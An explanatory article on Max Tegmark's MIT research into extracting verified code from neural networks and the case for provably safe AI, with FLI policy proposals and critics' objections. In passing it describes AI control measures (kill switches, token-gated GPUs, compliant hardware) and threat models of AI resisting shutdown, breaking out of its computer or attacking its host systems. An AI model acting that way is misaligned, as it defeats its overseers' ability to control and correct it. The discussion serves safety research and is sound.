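# Turning neural networks into verified code: Max Tegmark's MIT research and the claim that AI can be proved safe

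## The research group and the ideas it combines

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leads a group that tries to turn neural networks into software that people can check. The group trains a network on a task, works out which algorithm it has learned, rewrites that algorithm as ordinary code, and then looks for a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. Tegmark argues that the same method, with AI doing most of the work, can lead to powerful AI systems that are provably safe.

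The published results mostly concern either short programs extracted from tiny networks or functions, typically under a hundred lines long, that language models wrote together with their proofs. These are far simpler than a modern chatbot, and people disagree about whether more effort will extend the results to chatbots.

The work draws on mechanistic interpretability, program synthesis and formal verification, which developed mostly separately. A function that sorts a list of numbers, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, can show what each contributes. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) include sorting among the test problems they propose for researchers. The task is to train a network on a spreadsheet of unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then automatically recover whatever sorting algorithm the network has learned.

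### What a network learns when it learns to sort

A programmer writes a sorting function as a series of instructions, for example to compare neighbouring numbers, swap them if they are in the wrong order, and repeat until nothing needs swapping. A neural network can learn to sort without being given such instructions. It is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. Training runs many unsorted lists through the network, measures how far each output is from the correctly sorted list, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. Calculus can find that direction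 because the output changes smoothly as the weights change. If training succeeds, the weights contain a sorting algorithm that nobody wrote down.

The formula for sorting two numbers, a and b, is short. If one unit computes u = max(0, a − b), then a − u is the smaller number and b + u is the larger. With a = 5 and b = 3, u is 2 and the outputs are 3 and 5. With the inputs reversed, u is 0 and they pass through unchanged. Someone who found the weights 1 and −1 leading into that unit in a trained network could recognise a comparison, but training rarely produces such simple weights. Weights of 2.5 and −2.5 into the unit and 0.4 out of it give exactly the same answers, as do infinitely many other combinations. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Opening the AI Black Box*, the MIT group's main paper on extraction, that the weights of their trained networks typically looked random for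 this kind of reason.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a neural network's weights and activations (the values its units take on a particular input), which computation the network performs. For a sorting network, the researcher would want to know whether it compares numbers in pairs, counts how often each value occurs, or uses a method not found in textbooks. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the work to neuroscience, with the great advantage that the researcher can see every connection and every unit's activity.

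A recurrent network reads a list one number at a time. After each number, it updates a set of internal values called its hidden state, which is all it keeps of the list so far. A network that reports the largest number yet seen needs to keep only that number in its hidden state, but a network that sorts must keep the whole list in some form, because the smallest number may come last. The contents of the hidden state are therefore a strong clue to the algorithm. MIPS, the group's 2024 extraction method, turns the hidden states of small recurrent networks into the variables of a Python program.

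That last step is an example of program synthesis, the automatic production of programs, a field that Michaud and colleagues trace back to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957. Synthesis may start from a description in words or from examples of inputs and outputs. Examples alone don't determine the program, because the same data may fit a program that sorts every list, one that only stores the answers for the example lists, and one that sorts short lists but returns long ones unchanged.

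Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways of getting code out of an AI system. A language model can write the program directly, or a second AI with full access to a trained network can convert what the network has learned into code. From here on, "extraction" refers only to the second method, which matters most when the network has learned something that no person knows how to program. Sorting illustrates extraction well but is a poor test of that case, because thousands of people have already published sorting code.

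### Testing a program and proving it

A sorting program extracted from a neural network could give the right answer on every list anyone has tried and still fail on another. On whether an AI model truly implements its intended function, Michaud and colleagues write, "Without formal proof, we can never be certain." Formal verification supplies such a proof in a form that a machine can check.

It begins with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that compares verification languages on classical algorithms, treats the specification as a contract that defines correctness. For sorting, the contract has two clauses. In Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, it looks like this, where s is the input list and t the output:

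```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
```

The first "ensures" line requires the output to be in order, meaning that the number at position i is no larger than the number at any later position j. The second requires the output to have the same elements as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Both are needed, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. The second line has to count repeats because, if it compared only which values occur, a program that turned 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 would pass.

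Testing means running a program on some inputs and checking the results. A computer commonly stores a whole number in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so there are roughly 2 × 10^96 different lists of ten numbers. A test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them. That is usually enough because most bugs show up on ordinary inputs, but the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. Unlike a random test, an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that nobody has tried. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites the Shellshock vulnerability, which went undiscovered for 25 years in a basic component of Unix systems.

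A proof covers all the lists at once. For example, a program might build its output by inserting the input numbers one at a time, each into its proper place. The claim to prove is that after k steps the output is in order and contains exactly the first k numbers of the input. Before the first step the output is empty, so the claim holds trivially. If it holds after k steps, inserting the next number in its proper place keeps the output in order and adds only that number, so the claim holds after k + 1 steps. The claim therefore holds when the input runs out, and at that point it is the same as the specification. The argument doesn't depend on which numbers are in the list or how many there are.

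People and language models both make mistakes in arguments like this, so a machine has to check every step. The group's work repeatedly uses three languages for this. In Dafny, and in Verus, a similar tool for programs in the widely used language Rust, the programmer writes the claim about k steps into the program as extra lines that have no effect when it runs. An automated solver then tries to fill in the routine reasoning. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the author builds a proof through commands and Lean checks the result. Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis from Tegmark's group, that more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

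A proof checker is a program that goes through a finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2025) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

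Much of Tegmark's case depends on this asymmetry. If an untrusted AI system writes both the sorting program and the proof, the checker should reject a faulty proof, whatever the system was trying to do. People still have to trust the checker and the specification. The 300-line figure understates how much software people must trust with the tools used here, though, because Dafny and Verus rely on automated solvers far larger than MetaMath's checker.

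Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to George Necula's 1998 thesis. Anyone who receives the sorting program can run the checker on its proof before running the program.

Formal verification is decades old but still rare. According to Tan, both writing the specification and constructing the proof take a lot of work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a frontier result in mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. Proofs in published projects often run to between three and ten lines for each line of code, and in large projects they can take years of expert work.

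Sorting is easy on both counts, and its specification is two lines that nobody disputes. "Safe" has no such definition, so Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that people can already state precisely, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before trying to formalise a requirement like not driving humanity extinct.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

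Tegmark has a role at each of the three institutions that come up repeatedly. At MIT he is a professor of physics, and students and young researchers do much of the work in his group. The MIPS paper had ten authors, nine at MIT and one at Harvard. Tan's thesis, which Tegmark supervised, is about training and organising language models to write verified programs.

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) builds tools for verified software and runs verification projects. According to its job advertisement for a scientist to work with Tegmark, it aims to replace untrusted neural networks with AI-written verified code that implements what the networks have learned. BAIF and the MIT group overlap heavily. The vericoding paper has thirteen authors, of whom eight gave BAIF as their affiliation and five, including Tegmark, gave MIT. Despite the similar name, BAIF is separate from Beneficial AI Research,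 the startup of Tegmark's co-author Steve Omohundro.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an advocacy organisation that volunteers ran at first. According to its *About us* page, it now has more than twenty full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking, and its mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. It published the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in AI development. FLI's *Max Tegmark* page lists Tegmark as founder and chair, while a Singapore conference listed him as president in April 2025.

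Neither the MIPS paper nor the vericoding paper lists FLI as an affiliation or funder. Still, Tegmark both argues in public that AI companies should slow down until they can guarantee safety and leads the research on how to guarantee it. This is a reason to keep the group's results separate from its forecasts, but not to doubt a proof, which a checker accepts or rejects regardless of who wrote it.

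Not all of the papers name a funder. In the preprint of the MIPS paper, Michaud and colleagues (2024) list funding from Erik Otto; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI; the Rothberg Family Fund for Cognitive Science; and the US National Science Foundation. The NSF money came through a graduate fellowship and a grant to the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, of which Tegmark is a member. Bursuc and colleagues thank a contributor of Lean specifications but name no funder.

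### From the 2023 paper to the Signal project

Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to Tegmark's 2018 talk "Intelligible Intelligence" and a 2013 paper by Omohundro. Their joint paper of September 2023, *Provably Safe Systems*, argues that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or beyond. MIPS followed in February 2024, with a journal version in December, as a first small demonstration that a computer could extract programs from trained networks without human inspection. The group also wrote a proof in Dafny for one of the extracted programs, which adds binary numbers. In September 2025 came the benchmark for vericoding, in which a language model receives a formal specification and has to produce both the program and its proof. Vericoding doesn't look inside a trained network, so the emphasis had by then moved from extracting programs from networks to having networks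 write them. By November 2025 Tegmark was describing work on verifying the messaging app Signal. In April 2026, at a workshop in Paris, BAIF and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, opened that work to the public as a challenge called the Signal Shot. Tegmark's slides for the workshop, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026), describe the division of labour at that point, in which humans write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

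## The case that provable safety is within reach

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that safety measures will face deliberate attack. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and they expect every such system to hack computers and break codes as well as the best human specialists. Some of these systems may turn against people, and terrorists may get hold of others. Much of today's safety work is extra training that makes a neural network behave more as people would like. Tegmark and Omohundro think this training is valuable but not enough, because an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can alter it. Testing a model before release isn't enough either because, as with any program, the tests can't cover every possible input.

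In their view, a mathematical proof holds however intelligent an AI becomes, because no system can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. They also argue, using Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic, that any safety property without a proof can be violated somehow, so only a proof can guarantee safety.

### Four steps to proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

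1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge that a task requires.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Find a proof that it does.

For many tasks, machine learning already discovers better methods than people do. Nobody can write a chatbot or translation program by hand that matches a trained one, but the trained program's knowledge is stored in a huge number of weights that nobody can read.

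They want humans to control the specification, with AI helping to check that it doesn't leave out a property people care about. They recommend starting with computer security, which would already help with AI safety because outsiders couldn't steal a powerful AI system from a computer that was proved secure against break-ins. Their other early targets include blockchains, critical infrastructure and encrypted messaging, which BAIF later took up in its work on Signal. To show how much security could improve, they mention that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

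Writing the code and finding the proof were the two hard steps in 2023. People had managed both for a few systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with an effort the two authors called "gargantuan". They were optimistic because AI was quickly learning to prove theorems. In 2020 an OpenAI language model proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. They conceded that AI didn't yet have all the abilities the plan needed, but expected it to acquire them soon. To anyone who thought this would take decades, they replied that most AI researchers had recently thought the same about GPT-4's abilities.

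### Why the finished systems would not be neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful AI systems that people eventually deploy to be mostly ordinary software, so their plan doesn't require anyone to prove things about a language model directly. They think the inner workings of such models are "far too messy" for that. They call their idea controversial, and it can sound like giving up the technology that made modern AI work. They respond that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, which matters only until the learning is over.

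Learning is a search for instructions that fit the data. Searching directly through Python programs is close to hopeless, because there are exponentially many of them and it is hard to tell from a wrong program how to fix it. Changing one character often breaks a program altogether. A large enough neural network can represent any computation, and because its output changes smoothly with its weights, training can adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

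When training ends, the weights stop changing and the smoothness is no longer needed. The network is now a fixed calculation that runs in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs), which can also run other kinds of software. For example, training could find the weights of the network that sorts two numbers only because its output responds smoothly to them. Once the network is trained, a program that compares a with b and swaps them if necessary gives identical results.

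They therefore expect verified software to perform at least as well as the trained network it replaces, and they think it may even be more efficient. They cite a 2022 paper by Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, which found that networks do worse than older methods on basic tasks with only a few variables, such as estimating the values between known data points.

In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested that only a small part of a large language model might need a proof. He predicted that the great majority of the model's trillion or so weights store facts and only a small part store algorithms. Researchers could then move the facts into a database and concentrate on proving things about the algorithms. As early evidence, he mentioned that researchers had found a map of the world inside Meta's language model Llama 2, along with a representation of which sentences are true.

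### Two routes to the code

One way to get the code is to ask the AI to write it. Language models still made mistakes in 2023, but they already helped programmers, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected them to eventually write the proofs as well. They compare this with what scientists do. A human brain is as hard to read as a neural network, yet people who can predict where a thrown object will land have also managed to write down equations for how objects move under gravity, and a computer can run those equations.

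The comparison also led to their main worry about this route. Humans are the only species that can put their knowledge into symbols fairly well, so an AI may need at least human-level intelligence before it can turn everything it has learned into code. Some researchers think that by then it will be too late to make AI safe.

A second AI extracts what the network has learned, so the network doesn't have to understand itself. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use mechanistic interpretability to diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, then to make it more trustworthy, and finally to guarantee that it is. The guarantee would be possible only once the tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code.

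They wrote that in one year the field had made more fundamental progress than all of traditional neuroscience. Researchers had found that language models reuse similar circuits, and they could sometimes break a model down into modules. People were still doing most of this work with hand-made techniques, and the two authors expected another jump in progress once powerful AI took it over.

In the December 2023 talk, Tegmark presented extraction as the alternative when an AI isn't capable enough to write the desired tool itself. His evidence was the binary addition program that the group had extracted and proved correct. He called it a toy example and used it to argue that the approach was "actually not impossible".

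### Why an untrusted AI could write the proof

Either route produces a program written by an AI and a proof that may be too long for anyone to read. Supporters accept this because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a small calculation shows roughly how much easier.

If each symbol in a proof could be only one of two kinds, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, candidate proofs that are 100 symbols long. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need almost three thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. To check one finished candidate, a computer has to read only 100 symbols and confirm that each step follows from earlier ones under the permitted rules. MetaMath's 300-line checker does this for a collection that had more than 23,000 theorems by 2023.

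Under the rules that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, an AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. Finding the proof remains hard, but they point out that AI has already mastered similar searches. DeepMind's AlphaZero became an expert Go player even though the number of possible games is astronomically large. Language models can also help by breaking a proof into parts. If a model guesses a useful halfway point, the search for one proof of 100 symbols becomes two searches for proofs of 50 symbols, which cuts the number of candidates from 10^30 to about 2 × 10^15. Large programs suit this approach because good programmers already build them from small functions and have an informal argument for why each one works.

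### Hardware that runs nothing else

Verifying one program does not stop a dangerous unverified program from running on another computer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard under which powerful chips and operating systems run only code that carries a proof of compliance, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. Their examples of such "provably compliant hardware" include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that cannot be flown into buildings and a GPU that will not run code without a proof. Programs on that GPU could not break its rules, just as physical objects cannot travel faster than light. The checks need not slow anything down much, since the operating system could keep a record of the proofs it had already accepted.

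The same idea extends from programs to physical actions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose "provable contracts", in which a secure device checks that an action satisfies a formal rule before allowing it. They apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would produce only designs that it could prove safe, and data centres would run only certified AI programs. The DNA synthesis machines and the drones would work only if given a proof of safety. Any one of these checks would be enough to stop the attack.

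Provably compliant hardware could also limit AI systems that people have chosen to deploy. Tegmark and Omohundro describe GPUs that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every AI system that depends on them by stopping the supply. Chips could be built to stop working outside a permitted area, and programs could be set to expire.

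The two authors would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains.

They admit that the proposal is complex and that some of its components don't exist yet. The paper ends with thirteen challenge problems covering what is missing. Six are about software: automating formal verification, building benchmarks for it, extending it to quantum computers, extending it to programs that reason with probabilities, automating interpretability, and building benchmarks for interpretability. Most of the MIT group's later work addresses these six. MIPS is an attempt to automate extraction, and the vericoding paper provides a verification benchmark.

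Five of the remaining problems concern physical devices. For example, they ask for a proof that a device will detect every physically possible attack, perhaps by combining sensors for temperature, radiation and pressure. The device could then erase its cryptographic keys, although an attacker might set off the alarm on purpose to disable the device. Another concerns governance, because they think no amount of technical work will help if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. The last is to find useful applications that would motivate people to build the tools.

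### The case by November 2025

Tegmark gave a simpler version of the argument in a short talk in November 2025. He proposed that the most powerful neural networks of the future should learn new algorithms and knowledge and write them out as formally verified software, and that people should deploy only the software, not the networks. He said that if Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer.

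In the talk, the AI writes out its own knowledge, and Tegmark doesn't mention a second AI that reads the network's weights, or the special hardware. He supports this approach with a conjecture that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted. His example is that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python. He expects an AI close to superintelligence to be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as provably safe code. In 2023 a similar comparison between species was the reason to fear that this method would become available too late. By 2025 it had become a reason for hope, because the method should work best on the systems that are hardest to trust. Tegmark gives no measurement to support the conjecture and doesn't return to the worry about timing.

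He also had evidence from his own field that hadn't existed in 2023. AI systems' success rate at proving human-written programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and he expected vericoding to get "so much better soon". The stated goal was now controllable tools. He made the argument to a general audience at a technology conference the same year. According to Web Summit's summary, *The 95% AI*, he said that tools with one or two of AI's three "superpowers", such as self-driving cars or the protein-folding system AlphaFold, can bring enormous benefits in medicine, transport and education, but that an AI with all three risks replacing people entirely. He presented vericoding alongside this advice.

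### What FLI has published

Tegmark and Omohundro want regulators to require developers to prove an AI system safe before deploying it, much as drug companies have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medicine. In December 2023, Tegmark said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without any figures on its side effects. A quantitative bound, which sets a limit on the probability of a given harm, is a weaker requirement than a proof that harm is impossible.

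The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked for both kinds of guarantee but promised less about when anyone could provide them. Its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) came out about a month after *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), its podcast episode about the joint paper. The policy divides AI systems into four levels of risk. A system that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe needs a quantitative bound and approval from national authorities. A system that could enable AGI needs a formal proof certified by an international agency. The proof has to cover cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, robustness to malicious use and "alignment with human values". FLI called for an immediate pause on all systems that didn't meet its standards, but did not claim that any company could already meet the highest one.

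The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2025) revised the scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. The requirements now depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with two of them needs a quantitative guarantee, which FLI compares to the rule that US nuclear plants must show a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. A system with all three counts as AGI and needs formal verification, including a proof that it will never resist being turned off. Alignment with human values, the hardest item to specify, is no longer on the list. Even with a proof, FLI would ban any system that used more than 10^27 calculations in training until countries agreed to lift the cap.

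According to the joint paper's abstract, provable safety "will soon be technically feasible". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote only that it "may soon be possible" for AI to write verifiable code that implements powerful machine-learned algorithms, and cited the paper. For quantitative guarantees, the institute cited *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that relies on a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the outside world. The institute also wrote that "we have no idea how to control" AGI.

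These positions are compatible, because FLI's policy doesn't depend on Tegmark's forecast being right. If nobody can supply the proof that the law demands, the law works as a ban on AGI. FLI also expects strict standards to push companies into finding ways to meet them.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent publications concentrate on what companies do now. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found no public plan from any of them that put numerical limits on the risk of losing control of an AI system. None of the index's 37 indicators requires a formal proof. When the first edition appeared, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the grading panel, said that no current safety work gave a quantitative guarantee, and that it might never be possible to give one for giant black boxes trained on vast amounts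 of data (Hardin, *AI Safety Index Released*, 2024). This supports Tegmark's case for deploying something other than the network, but it doesn't show that the alternative will work.

In September 2026, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI". Five days later, in the statement *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), called for licensing rules that would force companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. Aguirre didn't mention formal proof or define what would count as a guarantee.

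## The case that the tractable cases are far from frontier models

Critics of provable safety mostly like formal verification and doubt only how much it can do. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool that about a million developers use, and spent much of a PhD thinking about how such tools relate to formal proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds called verification an important part of a portfolio of safety work but objected to papers that overclaim. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson expected verification to keep making cars and drones safer but argued that it would not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term.

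Both start from much the same observation, that people have so far proved things about objects they can describe completely, such as a sorting function. People cannot completely describe a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of the day) or the world it acts on.

### Large networks and the code meant to replace them

Hatfield-Dodds first addresses proofs about a model's weights. Even a very small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic to simplify the problem would describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks its conclusions would be irrelevant.

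Conceding this does little harm to Tegmark and Omohundro's case, because they also consider such models too messy for proofs. But their plan then depends entirely on replacing the network with ordinary software, and Hatfield-Dodds has two objections to that.

The first objection is that the verified software will be uncompetitive. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit code to beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People should use code where it works better, but neural networks will still do the remaining tasks, and somebody has to deal with their risks. Tegmark's proposed ban on AGI without safety guarantees would protect verified software from competition but wouldn't make it better at those tasks.

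Hatfield-Dodds's second objection applies to Tegmark's more recent proposal to deploy only tools. Someone can ask a capable tool which action would be best, request the answer as robot commands, run them, and ask again. This loop takes a few lines of code and turns the tool into an agent. Verification doesn't prevent this, because every part of the tool can meet its specification while the loop runs.

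The objection that tools can easily be turned into agents is strongest against general tools, which can answer almost any question about what to do next. Running AlphaFold in a loop produces only a long list of protein shapes, and Tegmark's examples of good tools in 2025 were similarly narrow. The two objections reinforce each other because the tools that are hard to turn into agents also can't do most of a chatbot's work.

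### Proofs about symbols and machines in the world

Dickson's main argument is that a proof covers a system of symbols with fixed rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, flawless software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

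Makers of self-driving cars also have strong reasons to prove them safe. Verification helps to check the cars' models of their surroundings, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that a proof that a drone cannot hurt anyone would be worth so much money that examples would already exist if it were remotely practical.

The inference works better for drones than for software. Verified code was rare because the labour cost too much, not because people didn't know how to produce it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. So rarity in 2024 was a poor guide to rarity two years later, at least where labour was the only obstacle. Dickson thinks the obstacle for drones and viruses is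 a lack of knowledge.

Both critics chose the same example, the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should work only when given a proof of safety. According to Dickson, precisely predicting what a new virus will do to a person requires simulating the virus and the body together, perhaps for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and they needed an unusually simple cell to do it. Simulating the estimated 36 trillion cells in a human body for one year would take about 10^18 times as much simulated cell time, not counting the interactions between cells.

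The simulation would also need starting data. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The map filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would fill about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that around 40% of human RNA is unidentified and said the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

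*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* tries to handle such cases with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

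Even a correct proof about a DNA machine covers only its design. Dickson points out that the owner of a particular machine has no simple way to confirm that its circuits match the design and contain no back door or manufacturing defect. A full inspection would require taking the machine apart, and giving strangers that much access creates its own security problems. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. This weakens one of the main attractions of proofs, that anybody can check them with very little trust. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting hardware is meant to solve this, but proving that it works is one of their unsolved problems.

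Dickson also expects help from AI to come too late. In 2024 there was good evidence that AI would help to find proofs, but little that it would help to model the world or write specifications. Human experts have put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain scanning without getting close to the models that the plan needs, so an AI that merely matches them might not get there either. A superintelligence might, but by then the threats would already have arrived. The weakest step in his argument is the assumption that a vast number of expert-level AIs would make no great difference, since they could do a lot of mathematics and programming very quickly. However, they could not produce missing data, such as new brain scans, by reasoning alone.

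### Replies from supporters

One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the researchers made, since simulating whole bodies would be necessary only to prove that arbitrary DNA is safe. The commenter gave narrower examples, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Programmers could specify and verify such a check, because comparing an order with a list of forbidden sequences is ordinary computation. It would help against smallpox but not against a new, unlisted virus, and Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario begins with terrorists using AI to design a virus. So the commenter is right about the narrower proposals, but Dickson's criticism still applies to that scenario.

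Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the past is a poor guide because both the need for verification and the technology for it may soon change rapidly. Over the next decade, people will probably face much more powerful adversaries, and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. Omohundro agreed that moving to provably safe replacements would be very hard and "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

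The reply's main point was that people should design systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. The halting problem shows why the difference matters. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But programmers can write programs that plainly do stop, such as a loop that runs exactly ten times, and a computer's owner can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof.

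The same distinction applies to a more recent argument about the limits of AI security. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) extended the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that any consistent set of mathematical rules above a certain strength leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST (2026), the US standards agency where Apostol Vassilev works, presented his result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro had used a different theorem of Gödel's to argue that only a proof is enough. A limit on AI systems in general doesn't rule out a proof about one system designed to be simple enough to verify, just as the halting problem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular loop ends. The limit does count against expecting a permanent guarantee for a general chatbot.

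Elsewhere, Omohundro proposed that engineers model a system formally in a tool like Lean, specify a class of adversaries, and design the system so they can prove that no adversary in that class could break a stated rule, for example by extracting its cryptographic keys. He wanted this for software, cryptography, hardware that might leak signals to hostile sensors, and social mechanisms that manipulators might exploit. Each guarantee would cover only the adversaries the designers specified.

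This answers Dickson well where people control the design. Chip makers already follow design rules that keep their products predictable, and programmers can restrict themselves to code that is easy to analyse. But people did not design the human immune system, and they cannot redesign voters to make their reactions to a message easier to prove things about. Dickson's argument about viruses therefore largely stands, and Omohundro's social mechanisms look much harder to verify than cryptographic keys.

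Other researchers dispute the premise that frontier models are beyond the reach of formal methods. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) is the abstract of a June keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference. The speaker promised efficient ways to certify that AI systems write secure code and to certify their risk of catastrophic conversations. According to the abstract, these certificates support firmer conclusions about untested cases than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A risk certificate is probably closer to the quantitative bounds that FLI asks for in its middle tier than to a proof that a harm can never happen.

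### Verifying the software around the models

Much of the recent work verifies only the software around the model, such as the operating system it runs on or the program that delivers its answers. A proof that the computer is secure holds even if the model tries to break out and nobody understands how the model works. This is a much weaker guarantee than safe AI, but programmers can write down what it requires.

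Quinn Dougherty writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI, and at the end of 2025 renamed it from *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Dougherty still liked the position paper behind the old name but found it "very scifi", and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. Dougherty also thought the word "guarantee" failed to convey the Swiss cheese model of safety, which combines several imperfect layers of protection whose holes don't line up. Dougherty recommended Nora Ammann's *AI Resilience*, whose section on physical infrastructure depends on AI making verified software cheap.

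Dougherty separates two kinds of pessimism about formal methods. The first concerns the gap between a specification and the world. For example, a proof that a program keeps a key secret can be correct even though an attacker can work out the key from the chip's power use. The second concerns elicitation and validation, which mean finding out what people need from a system and checking that the specification captures it. Mike Dodds made this second case in *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 article for Galois, a company that sells formal methods. Both kinds apply to ordinary infrastructure as well as to AI, so verifying servers instead of models reduces these difficulties but doesn't remove them.

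Interest in this narrower aim has grown among people who work on AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may do things that people can't fully monitor and may attack the systems they run on. Proving only the properties that people can define would still remove many openings for attack, and AI coding agents may make the proofs practical.

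*Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks page that opened a public discussion in June, summarises work on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. This is a separate question from whether anyone can prove a model safe.

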